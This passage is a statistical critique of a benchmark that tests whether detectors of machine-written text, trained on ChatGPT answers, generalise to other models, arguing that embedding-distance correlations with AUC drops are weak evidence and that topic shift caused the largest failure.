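Even a correct distance may not predict how much a model's performance will drop. Baidya, Baidya and Chawla tested this on detectors of machine-written text in their benchmark *Detecting the Machine* (March 2026). They trained five language-model classifiers to distinguish ChatGPT's answers from human ones, then tested them, without retraining, on answers from five other models. To measure how far each of these models' text lay from ChatGPT's, they reduced DeBERTa's internal vectors for the text to 64 dimensions, fitted a Gaussian to each set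 of vectors and computed three distances between the Gaussians.

They expected detectors to do worse on more distant models. The rank correlations between distance and the fall in AUC were all negative. The two columns are HC3, a collection of questions from several fields, and ELI5, which contains requests for simple explanations:

| Distance | HC3 | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| KL | −0.30 (p = 0.15) | −0.44 (p = 0.03) |
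| Wasserstein-2 | −0.37 (p = 0.07) | −0.32 (p = 0.12) |
| Fréchet | −0.37 (p = 0.07) | −0.32 (p = 0.12) |

Baidya and colleagues explain this by "proximity confusion". Two Qwen models were among the closest to ChatGPT and caused the largest falls.

The evidence for a negative relationship is weak. The Fréchet distance here is the square of the Wasserstein-2 distance, so it ranks the models identically and provides no further evidence. Only one of the other four correlations has a p-value below 0.05. The p-values are also consistent with treating the 25 detector-model pairs as independent, although five models give only five distinct distances. With five independent points, only a perfect reversal of the ranking would reach p < 0.05. Most of the drops in detector performance on HC3 were small, at most 0.085, and the DeBERTa detector improved on the new models. If the Gaussian fits used only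 the 200 answers per model and dataset, each fit had to estimate 2,080 variances and covariances from that sample.

The result is evidence against using such a distance to forecast accuracy. A detector's accuracy depends on whether the machine text has moved closer to human text, which a distance between ChatGPT and another model does not measure. Machine text that moves away from both ChatGPT's text and human text can become easier to detect.

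If only the means of the Gaussians differed, the KL values on HC3 would correspond to H ≈ 0.33 for the smaller Qwen model and 0.63 for Llama-3.1. The BERT detector had an AUC of 0.967 on ChatGPT's text, so at these distances the angle formula guarantees an AUC of at least 0.63 for Qwen and 0.20 for Llama-3.1. The measured values were 0.917 and 0.944. The guarantee was therefore much weaker for Llama-3.1 than for Qwen, although the detector did slightly better on Llama-3.1. This does not contradict the certificates, which bound the worst case.

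The largest failure in the benchmark came from a change of subject matter. On ELI5, the DeBERTa detector's AUC was between 0.50 and 0.61 for text from each of the five models, which is close to guessing.
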